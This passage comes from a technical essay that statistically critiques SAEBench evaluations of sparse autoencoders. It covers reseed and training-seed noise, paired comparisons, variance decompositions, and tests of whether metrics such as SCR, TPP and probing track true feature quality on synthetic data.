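The standard deviation of the gap is therefore σ√2. If the two SAEs are equally good on average and the noise roughly follows a bell curve, 95% of gaps will be smaller than 1.96 × σ√2, or 2.77σ.

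In practice nobody knows σ. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. The usual correction is to replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. For five runs that number is 2.776, and the threshold becomes:

minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes at k = 5, s is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008.

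Suppose the researcher has modified an SAE's activation function. The old version gets the mean scores in the table. The new one raises k-sparse probing (k = 1) from 0.722 to 0.745, sae-probes from 0.800 to 0.812, and TPP with 50 latents from 0.094 to 0.150. The TPP gain of 0.056 is well below the threshold of 0.083, even though it is the largest in relative terms, at 60%. The k-sparse probing gain of 0.023 also falls short of its threshold, 0.035. Two equally good SAEs would show a gap that large about one time in seven. Only the sae-probes gain, 0.012 against a threshold of 0.008, is hard to attribute to reseed noise.

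Two SAEs whose gap falls below the threshold may still differ in quality, but this comparison can't establish that they do. The 5% error rate applies to a single comparison, so a researcher who tries ten equally good variants and reports the best one will pass the threshold by luck more than 5% of the time.

Chanin considers a single seed enough for "almost any plausible comparison" on probing, autointerp and RAVEL's disentangle score. This seems too optimistic for k-sparse probing at k = 1, where his two Gemma Scope SAEs average 0.722 and 0.756. The difference of 0.034 is just under the threshold, even though one SAE is four times as wide as the other. Many architectural changes are subtler than that.

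The problem is worse for TPP with 10 latents. Its standard deviation on the larger Gemma SAE was 0.010, so the threshold is about 0.04, which exceeds the score of 0.025. By this rule, even an SAE that scored zero would not be reliably worse. For the smaller Gemma SAE, Chanin's average on the same metric was 0.037, while the SAEBench team had published 0.025. If these scores had come from two different SAEs, one would have appeared almost 50% better than the other.

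### Scoring both SAEs with the same seed

The threshold of 3.93s assumes that the two scores vary independently, but SAEs scored with the same seed share some of their noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for the similar case of two language models that answer the same questions. The variance of the gap is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation across seeds is ρ, the variance of the gap is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 the threshold is still 3.93s. At ρ = 0.5 the variance halves and the threshold falls to 2.78s, and at ρ = 0.9 the threshold is 1.24s. (Miller's own example with a correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction in variance of one third, but his formula gives one half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparisons because they make a test more sensitive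 without requiring extra resources, and points out that the variance could fall to zero if the scores were perfectly correlated. Pairing helps only if the correlation is positive, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) specifies. If a sample of texts that favoured one SAE tended to hurt the other, sharing a seed would make the gap noisier.

For example, suppose SAE A scores 0.712, 0.728, 0.719, 0.731 and 0.720 on five seeds, and SAE B scores 0.724, 0.737, 0.733, 0.741 and 0.730 on the same seeds. Each SAE's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so a single pair of runs with independent seeds would need a gap of nearly 0.03 to separate them. The average gap is only 0.011. But B scores higher on every seed, by 0.009 to 0.014, and the standard deviation of the gap is only 0.002, because most of the noise is shared and cancels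 when one score is subtracted from the other.

We can't assume that SAE scores are this strongly correlated, because a shared seed does not give two SAEs the same near-ties or, in autointerp, the same sample of latents. Chanin used the same five seeds on all four of his SAEs, so his individual runs on the two Gemma SAEs could give a first estimate of ρ, but his tables report only each SAE's spread. To estimate the spread of the gap, a researcher needs to score both SAEs on several shared seeds, not just one.

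If B beats A on a single shared seed, another sample of texts might still have favoured A. Using several seeds addresses this, but every seed uses the same tasks. Reseeding sae-probes keeps the same 113 datasets, so the standard deviation of 0.002 does not account for how the benchmark's choice of concepts could affect the result.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and the same reasoning applies to probing tasks. Suppose B beats A by an average of 0.012 over the 113 tasks, and the gain has a standard deviation of 0.05 across tasks. The standard error of the average gain is 0.05/√113, or 0.0047, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.021. With the 35 tasks in SAEBench's original metric, the standard error would be 0.0085 and the interval would include zero.

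Related tasks would widen these intervals. When Miller accounted for related questions in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. None of this is a problem for a researcher who claims only that B is better on these particular tasks. But researchers who introduce architectures usually want to claim that the new SAE represents concepts better in general, and that claim has to account for the variation between tasks.

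### Changing the autointerp procedure

A new seed leaves all the deliberate choices in an evaluation unchanged, such as which texts to use and which language model describes the latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Sinie van der Ben et al., July 2026) varied those choices for autointerp and compared the effects with the effect of changing the SAE's architecture.

They scored descriptions in four ways. Detection is close to the version in SAEBench. In simulation, a language model predicts from the description how strongly the latent will fire, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Fuzzing tests whether the marked tokens in a sequence are the ones the description fits. Purity measures whether the sequences that activate the latent most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

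The team ran one experiment for each of four choices in the procedure:

- **Text source:** a general collection called the Pile, the web text collection C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten sequences from the 100 that activate a latent most.
- **Describing model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

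In a fifth experiment they kept the procedure fixed and compared ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. They ran all five experiments on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 latents in each. Gemini Flash judged the descriptions throughout.

They then used a statistical model to divide the variance in scores among the five factors. The table gives each factor's share in per cent, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

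| Scoring method | Text source | Draw | Describing model | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four choices together outweighed architecture for every scoring method on both models. Architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus (the paper's main text gives 11%).

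Scores for individual latents were especially unstable. For one latent in the Pythia SAE, all five draws produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. When van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten latents with the best simulation scores on each draw, the lists overlapped no more than random lists would. This instability matters to anyone who uses autointerp to choose latents to study.

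The table overstates the problem for comparisons between whole SAEs. The shares depend on how widely the team varied each factor, and the team included sources as different as web text and computer code. A researcher comparing two SAEs would normally test both on the same source. The variance from text source would then affect the comparison only to the extent that changing the source helps one SAE more than the other.

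Much of the variance between draws would cancel in the same way. On Pythia, the average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. On Apertus they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. The two series have a correlation above 0.99, even though they come from different language models and different SAEs. If each latent's score varied independently, an average over 239 latents, as on Pythia, would have a standard error of only about 0.02, too small to explain these swings. Some property of each draw must have raised or lowered nearly all the scores together. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect the sequences used for scoring, since the descriptions hardly changed. The average scores span 0.65 across the draws, while the gap between the two models on any one draw stays between about 0 and 0.07.

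The small share for architecture is also hard to interpret. The SAEs on Apertus differed greatly in sparsity. The reported share of inactive latents implies an L0 of about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE and about 160 for the BatchTopK SAE. Such a mismatch would normally exaggerate the differences between architectures. In detection, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62. But the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62 in the experiment on describing models, with the Pile as the text source and Gemini Flash as both describer and judge. Two evaluations of one SAE, under what should have been nearly the same conditions, therefore differed by as much as the architectures did.

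The study gives good reason to distrust comparisons of autointerp scores across papers, which often use different texts, prompts and describing models. It is weaker evidence against comparisons within SAEBench, which keeps these fixed and averages over 1,000 latents. Under those conditions, Chanin's five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.004.

### What reseed noise leaves unexplained

Reseed noise is a serious problem for TPP and for SCR with many latents, but it is small for several other metrics. A researcher who scores each SAE once can detect a gap of 0.004 in RAVEL's disentangle score, 0.008 in sae-probes at k = 5 and 0.016 in autointerp. Averaging over more seeds would lower these thresholds. Yet Chanin had trouble separating variants of one architecture, even with sae-probes. His reseed study could not show why, because it scored the same trained SAEs each time. When researchers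 compare two designs, they usually train one SAE of each, and another training run of the same design could have produced a better or worse SAE.

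## Comparing SAEs that were trained more than once

SAE training starts from random weights, and the training loss has many local minima, where no small change to the weights would lower the loss. Two runs with the same settings and data but different random seeds can reach different minima and so produce SAEs with different latents.

### How much two training runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They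 counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Comparing more runs matched more latents, but the gains were slow. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

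Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. For example, one Pythia SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of when it fired. The latent matched to it in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words.

Differences like this can change a probing score. Suppose that on each of 10 of the 35 k-sparse probing tasks, half of training runs produce a clean latent and reach an accuracy of 0.85, while the other half reach 0.75. If the tasks are independent, the average over all 35 will vary between runs of the same design with a standard deviation of √10 × 0.05/35, or 0.0045. The gap between two runs will have a standard deviation of 0.006. Rescoring the same two SAEs on more texts would measure this gap more precisely but would not show that it came from luck in training.

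In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent recurred across runs. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. They also studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 33,000 latents, the same layer and width that Chanin used for his comparisons. There, 55% of latents were stable, 1% were unstable, and the other 44% appeared in some runs but not others. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule is looser. It compares only decoder directions and lets several latents share a partner.

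This work also helps explain why reconstruction scores hardly change between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of latents in GPT-2 SAEs and found that losing stable latents reduced explained variance much more than losing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents of different runs also covered much the same region of activation space, though few individual directions matched. Different sets of directions in one region can reconstruct an activation about equally well. But the score from k-sparse probing with a single latent depends on whether one of those directions lines up with the labelled concept, which can change from run to run.

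Two other studies found that scores can settle long before the latents do. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and k-sparse probing were close to the reference even with small amounts of data. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, 2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and only 29% did at 50 million. The study varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of its three published examples, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs with independent seeds might have matched even less.

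*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more extreme case. In training runs with limited compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the value for random directions. Longer training increased the similarity between seeds.

Reproducibility can't replace the other metrics, because an SAE can learn the same poor latents every time it is trained. On GPT-2, 81% of the latents in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64. Yet Karvonen and colleagues found that other designs beat ReLU SAEs on five of SAEBench's eight metrics.

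SAEBench scores are also a poor measure of reproducibility. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the latents that recurred most often across their runs, trained it briefly and compared it with a standard TopK SAE. It scored higher than the standard SAE on k-sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656) and autointerp (0.850 against 0.818), but lower on SCR (0.258 against 0.269) and TPP (0.090 against 0.107).

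### Four very different SAEs

Chanin trained two groups of SAEs to find out which SAEBench metrics can tell designs apart. The first group was meant to be easy. It consisted of two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs, with k = 50 and k = 100 for each design. Chanin trained each of them once, on 1.5 billion tokens, and saved 28 snapshots along the way. He scored every snapshot and computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each metric:

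signal-to-noise ratio = (standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores) / (standard deviation of an SAE's scores around its own trend)

The averages leave out the first 100 million tokens, and subtracting a smooth trend curve removes steady improvement during training. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs' scores differ by about as much as one SAE's score fluctuates between snapshots.

| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
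|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.4 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 to 16 | 5.4–6.6 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents | 3.5–3.9 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| TPP, 5, 10 or 500 latents | 1.1–1.6 |

Chanin writes that choosing a winner from one snapshot is "roughly a coin flip" when the ratio is 2 or less, which is too pessimistic for a comparison of two SAEs. If the true gaps and the noise are both normally distributed, a single snapshot of each SAE puts a random pair in the right order with probability 1/2 + arctan(r)/π, where r is the ratio. This probability is 84% for autointerp and 77% for a metric with a ratio of 1.1. Picking the best of four is harder, but even metrics with low ratios carry some information about SAEs that differ this much.

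The high ratio for mean squared error reflects both architecture and k, which also varies within the group. An SAE allowed to use 100 latents will nearly always reconstruct better than one allowed to use 50. The GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Doubling k from 32 to 64 in a TopK SAE raised explained variance from 0.862 to 0.892. Switching to HierarchicalTopK at k = 64, which trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity, lowered it to 0.876. If the two effects had the same relative sizes in Chanin's group, architecture would account for about a fifth of the variance between the SAEs, and the ratio for architecture alone would be nearer 7 than 14. The probing scores also depend on L0, so their ratios for architecture alone would probably be lower too.

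The ratio also doesn't account for luck in training. All the snapshots of an SAE come from the same initial weights, so a lucky start could raise all their scores, and the increase would count as signal. Chanin argues that one run of each SAE is broadly enough here because the SAEs are so different, and that repeating runs of this length would have cost too much. It is plausible that one run is enough for the metrics at the top of the table, but this is hard to justify for those at the bottom.

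### Four similar SAEs, three training runs each

The second group is closer to the comparisons that researchers usually make. It contains four variants of one design, a Matryoshka SAE with k = 100. A standard Matryoshka SAE keeps the same group sizes throughout training, such as the first 2,048 latents and the first 8,192. Chanin's variants instead draw n group sizes at random at every training step, where n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and also train the full set of latents. He trained each variant with three seeds on 300 million tokens, 12 runs in total. He scored nine snapshots from each run, all taken after a warm-up period, which gives 108 scores for each metric.

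With repeated runs, Chanin could divide the variance in each metric into three parts:

- **Variant variance:** average all 27 scores for each variant, and take the variance of the four averages.
- **Training-seed variance:** average the nine snapshots of each run, take the variance across the three runs of a variant, and average the result over the four variants.
- **Snapshot variance:** take the variance of the nine scores within each run, and average it over the 12 runs.

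Each part's share is that part divided by the sum of all three. A metric useful for choosing between these variants should have a large variant share and a small seed share.

| Metric | Training seed | Variant | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Autointerp | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
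| RAVEL disentangle | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

For k-sparse probing with one latent, the training seed accounts for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%. Someone who trained one SAE of each variant and compared these scores would mostly be comparing seeds. The seed share falls to 45% when the classifier can use ten latents, though it does not fall steadily in between. We would expect a lower share if different runs represent a concept with different sets of directions, because a classifier with several latents can combine them.

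Mean squared error shows the opposite pattern, with a seed share that rounds to zero. Its snapshot share of 0.61 partly reflects real improvement, because reconstruction was still getting better over the period the snapshots cover. Chanin notes that this lowers the variant share of any metric that improves with training. For TPP with ten latents, most of the variance is also between snapshots.

None of the three parts is a separate term for reseed noise. If Chanin scored all 12 runs on the same texts, the runs would share much of this noise, so it would have little effect on the comparison. If each run had its own texts, the noise would be counted as training-seed variance. This matters most for k-sparse probing with one latent, where rescoring a single SAE gives a standard deviation of 0.009.

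### Testing the variance analysis

Even if the four variants were equally good, their averages would differ slightly by chance, so the variant share would not be exactly zero. To allow for this, Chanin ran 5,000 simulations, each with 108 scores of pure noise. The variant share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one simulation in a thousand, and he used 0.20 as his threshold for reliable evidence of a difference between variants. Of the 34 scores he tested, seven exceeded it: four "core reconstruction metrics", sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle.

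The seven metrics that met the threshold amount to four distinct measurements: live latents, reconstruction, sae-probes and RAVEL. One of the four core metrics is the fraction of latents that ever fire, which has the highest variant share of all (0.78). The other three measure reconstruction, using mean squared error, explained variance, and the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction. Explained variance is mean squared error rescaled, so the two always rank SAEs identically on the same tokens, and cosine similarity is closely related to both. The two sae-probes scores come from the same datasets, so they also count as one measurement. The two scores for damage to the language model's predictions, cross-entropy loss and KL divergence, fell below the threshold, with variant shares of 0.16 and 0.12.

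There is a more serious problem with the simulation. It treats all 108 scores as independent, but the nine snapshots of a run share their initial weights and much of their training. Suppose that the four variants are equally good and that only the seed affects the score, so that all nine snapshots of a run score the same. The average of three runs has a third of the variance of a single run, so the variant variance will be about a third of the training-seed variance. The variant share will typically be:

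(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

This is above the bar of 0.20 even though the variants do not differ, so the bar is too low for any metric with a large seed share.

A fairer test compares the variant variance with the variance between training runs. Chanin did not report one, but his published shares are enough to calculate it approximately:

F = 3 × (variant share) / (training-seed share)

If the variants are equally good, F should be around 1. With four variants and three runs of each, F exceeds 4.07 by chance only 5% of the time, assuming scores are roughly normally distributed across runs.

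Mean squared error passes this test easily, with an F above 200. So does sae-probes, with an F of about 10 at k = 1 and about 8 at k = 5. RAVEL disentangle has an F of only about 3. Its variant share of 0.25 passed Chanin's threshold, but its seed share is 0.26, so the differences between variants could plausibly come from random variation in training. The test is weak with only three runs per variant, so the variants may still differ on RAVEL, but this experiment does not establish that they do.

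The case for sae-probes is also less secure when values of k other than 1 and 5 are considered. F is 1.3 at k = 2, and about 2.3 and 2.4 at k = 10 and k = 16. There is no obvious reason why a classifier with one latent or five should detect a difference that a classifier with two misses. The seed share at k = 2 is 0.34, about four times the share at k = 1 and k = 5. Chanin warns that the individual values are imprecise because each comes from just three runs per variant.

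Some metrics that failed Chanin's bar do better on this test. Autointerp has an F of about 4.4, just above the critical value of 4.07, and TPP with two latents has an F of about 6.4. But when we test 34 scores, one or two should exceed the critical value by chance, so neither result is strong evidence without more runs. F is 0.2 for k-sparse probing with one latent and 0.6 for SCR with ten latents, so we see no sign of a difference between variants on either metric.

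A metric can also fail this test because the variants don't differ in what it measures. We don't know how much the four variants differ in the quality of their latents. Adding more random groups shifts weight in the training loss from the full set of latents to partial sets, so it makes sense that n = 1 reconstructs best and n = 4 worst. But the same change might have almost no effect on how well a single latent detects a profession or a programming language, in which case a probing score that found no difference would be correct. The experiment shows that most metrics can't guide a choice between these four variants, but not how large a real improvement they would miss.

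The short training runs may also exaggerate the problem. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs from different seeds shared more latents after longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Training-seed variance might therefore be smaller in runs longer than Chanin's 300 million tokens, but it is unlikely to disappear. Chanin's runs were not unusually short, since the SAEBench team trained on 500 million tokens.

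### Winners and rankings

Researchers usually want to know which variant is best, so Chanin also recorded the winner for each seed. The three seeds produced three different winners on nine of the 34 scores, including k-sparse probing with one latent, SCR with ten latents, TPP with ten latents and sae-probes at k = 16.

Chance alone would often produce three different winners. If each seed's winner were drawn at random from the four variants, the probability of all three being different would be (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 0.375. About 13 of the 34 scores would then show this result, more than the nine that Chanin found. He acknowledges this and treats the count as an illustration rather than as separate evidence.

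On another nine scores, the same variant won with all three seeds, although chance would produce only about two such cases. However, several of the nine are near-duplicate measures of reconstruction. Another is TPP with 500 latents, where scores fall during training, so the winner is the variant whose score has fallen least.

Full rankings contain more information than winners. For each pair of seeds, Chanin compared the two rankings of the four variants using Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was +1.00 for mean squared error and +0.67 for both autointerp and sae-probes at k = 1. For RAVEL disentangle it was only +0.20, which fits its low F. It was −0.20 for both SCR and TPP with ten latents, and −0.33 for k-sparse probing with one latent. With four variants and three seeds, random rankings give a negative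 average more than half the time, so these negative values do not mean that one seed tends to reverse another's ranking.

Chanin also checked whether different metrics rank the SAEs in the same order, leaving out metrics with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1. The average correlation between metrics was +0.44 in the first group, which had large differences, and +0.08 among the similar Matryoshka variants. A researcher comparing small changes could therefore make almost any variant look best by choosing a metric that favors it.

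Several metrics depend on L0, so using two values of k in the first group may have contributed to the agreement there. Both averages also include several settings of the same metric, which often agree for trivial reasons. A correlation between two rankings of only four SAEs is also very imprecise. In the second group, k-sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, which Chanin calls a stark disagreement, but two random rankings of four SAEs have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 9 times in 24.

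Metrics in SAEBench can disagree for a good reason, because Karvonen and colleagues chose them to measure different properties, and a variant can improve one property while harming another. But if the disagreement came from real trade-offs between these variants, each metric should rank the variants similarly when the SAEs are retrained. Most metrics do not, so noise is the more likely explanation for much of the disagreement.

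### Differences large enough to show

SAEBench can still separate some designs on SCR when the gap is large. Karvonen and colleagues defend SCR and absorption by pointing to the 30 to 40% lead of hierarchical designs, and on SCR a lead that large is well above reseed noise. The larger Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin rescored averaged 0.263 on SCR with 20 latents, the setting the SAEBench team uses. A 30% gain would be about 0.08, and the minimum reliable difference at that setting is 0.03.

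Training-seed variance is harder to rule out. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order but did not report repeated runs with different seeds. Chanin's figures don't help much either, because they measure the seed's share of the total variance rather than its absolute size. His seed share for SCR with 20 latents is 0.68, but the spread between runs could still be tiny or large compared with a margin of 30%.

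The SAEBench results offer a partial substitute for repeated runs. SAEBench trained a separate SAE of each design for every combination of six target L0 values and three widths. Three of those L0 values (40, 80 and 160) fall in the range where Matryoshka SAEs did best, so the comparison there involves nine separately trained SAEs of each design. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption worsened for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka. Luck in individual training runs would be unlikely to produce such regular trends.

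Chanin's first group shows the same pattern. SCR with 2 to 20 latents had a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.5 to 3.9, higher than RAVEL disentangle or autointerp, although the difference in k may partly explain this. The same metric could not consistently rank the similar Matryoshka variants.

SCR can therefore detect a change as large as the move from a flat to a hierarchical design, at least on Gemma-2-2B. The advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. SCR can't rank close variants of one design, which is the more common task. Even the large margin is evidence in favor of Matryoshka SAEs only if SAEs with better latents actually get higher SCR scores.

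## Whether a score tracks feature quality

Averaging over more seeds, texts and training runs reduces the noise in a score but not its bias, a consistent tendency to favour the wrong SAE. Suppose SAE A has better latents than SAE B, but A's average score over all possible runs is 0.01 lower, and single scores vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher who scores each SAE once has a 24% chance of correctly preferring A. A researcher who averages 25 runs of each will almost always conclude, with high confidence, that B is better.

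Rerunning an evaluation can't reveal bias. To find it, a researcher needs some other reason to believe that one SAE is better, for example because the true features are known or because someone has deliberately damaged one of the SAEs.

### Reconstruction

Reconstruction scores are the steadiest in SAEBench, but an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 would get perfect scores and explain nothing. SAEs of ordinary size have the same problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for some decoders, two encoders can satisfy the same limits on reconstruction error and L0 and still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose a decoder has the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). One encoder can represent the activation (2, 1) by setting the first two latents to 2 and 1, and another can set the last two to 2.12 and 0.71. Both reconstructions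 are exact and both have an L0 of 2, so reconstruction scores cannot show which pair of latents corresponds to the language model's own features.

Good reconstruction does imply the right latents under strict conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimize the SAE's loss if they are so sparse that inputs almost never contain two at once, the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The toy model with French, legal language and sport meets the last two conditions but not the first, because some texts are both French and legal. Those are the texts where a latent that matches no feature improved reconstruction. SAEs on language models probably fail at least the first two conditions, since a typical token activates many features and the SAEs probably have fewer latents than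 there are features.

In SAEBench, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Yet the fifth-placed Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and k-sparse probing), although Karvonen and colleagues describe them on the project's website as only "near best" at probing. Gated SAEs beat P-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is "necessary but not sufficient".

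A disagreement between metrics shows that at least one of them is a poor measure of overall quality, but not which one. Two of the five metrics that favour Matryoshka SAEs are SCR and TPP, which have serious problems. Better evidence comes from synthetic data, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could compare SAEs with the features that generated the activations. Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best despite poor explained variance.

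### Scores that fall during training

Chanin argues that a score which falls steadily as an SAE trains must reflect something other than quality. He fitted straight lines to the SCR and TPP scores from his four long training runs, excluding the first 100 million tokens. For the BatchTopK SAE with k = 100, SCR and TPP with 500 latents fell by 0.060 and 0.062 per billion tokens, or between 0.08 and 0.09 each over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens. Probing, autointerp, RAVEL disentangle and reconstruction all improved over the same runs.

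The result depends on how many latents are switched off. TPP rose during training for all four SAEs when 2, 5 or 10 latents were switched off, but fell for all four when 50, 100 or 500 were. A researcher could therefore conclude that training helps or harms the same SAE, depending on the setting. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting. With the standard ten latents switched off, SCR changed by −0.065 per billion tokens for k = 50 and −0.033 for k = 100. It did not fall for the two Matryoshka SAEs at that setting.

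These results are evidence against SCR and TPP only if training improves the latents. That is a reasonable assumption early in training, but the loss rewards reconstruction at a given sparsity, and an SAE can improve this by learning worse latents. Absorption, for example, lowers L0 without harming reconstruction. If absorption increased during training, a good metric of disentanglement would fall more in BatchTopK SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to resist absorption. SCR with ten latents shows this pattern. Chanin did not track absorption in these runs, so the explanation is untested, and it doesn't account for the decline with 500 latents, which affected Matryoshka SAEs too.

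Chanin writes that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His slopes start at 100 million tokens, so they can't support a claim about untrained SAEs. In a separate test described below, an SAE with random weights scored almost exactly zero on SCR with ten latents.

### SAEs trained on known features

Synthetic data avoid the need to assume that training helps. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations generated from 16,384 known features, using five architectures (standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. Each SAE had 4,096 latents.

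He measured their true quality in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with feature 1 and 0.8 with feature 2, while latent B has 0.7 with feature 1 and 0.1 with feature 2. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives the higher total, so the MCC is (0.8 + 0.7)/2, or 0.75. MCC depends only on the decoder's directions. The other measure is an F1 score for how well each latent's firing predicts the firing of its closest feature, so it also depends on the encoder.

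Chanin then built synthetic versions of three SAEBench metrics. For k-sparse probing, he wrote 92 tasks that test for a given feature or a logical combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". For TPP he used 60 groups of four related features, and for SCR he used 9 to 12 pairs of features on each of three seeds. He could not include autointerp, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

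If a metric tracks feature quality, it should rank the 35 SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC. The table gives the rank correlations with MCC. The three columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in probing, and 10, 100 and 500 in TPP and SCR.

| Metric | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Probing, combinations | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
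| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing scores correlate positively with the quality of an SAE's directions throughout. TPP scores show no correlation at the standard setting of ten latents. For SCR, the correlation is good with ten latents but strongly negative with 500, where SAEs with better directions tend to get lower scores.

With ten latents, TPP improves during training but doesn't correlate with MCC. With 500, it declines during training but has a correlation of +0.60. Chanin also ran TPP on features that he expected the SAEs to miss because they fire too rarely to get one of the 4,096 latents. A score on these features should be a poor measure of the SAE's quality, yet its correlation with MCC was +0.42, +0.75 and +0.71 at the three settings, higher than for the features the SAEs should have learned. In the same test of single-feature probing, the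 correlation stayed between 0 and 0.23.

SCR with ten latents does better in this test than one would expect from the audit's advice to avoid it. If we treat the SAEs as independent, a correlation of 0.65 across 35 SAEs has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which includes both correlations for single-latent probing. Chanin's case against the standard setting rests mainly on two other results.

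Chanin constructed a perfect SAE, or oracle, whose decoder contains the first 4,096 true directions and whose encoder returns the true strength of each feature. By definition, its MCC and F1 are both 1. On SCR with ten latents, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin doesn't explain why, but the fixed number of latents may be partly responsible. When the spurious signal is a single feature, only one of the oracle's latents needs to be switched off. SCR switches off ten, and the other nine may carry information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the same signal over ten latents would lose nothing useful.

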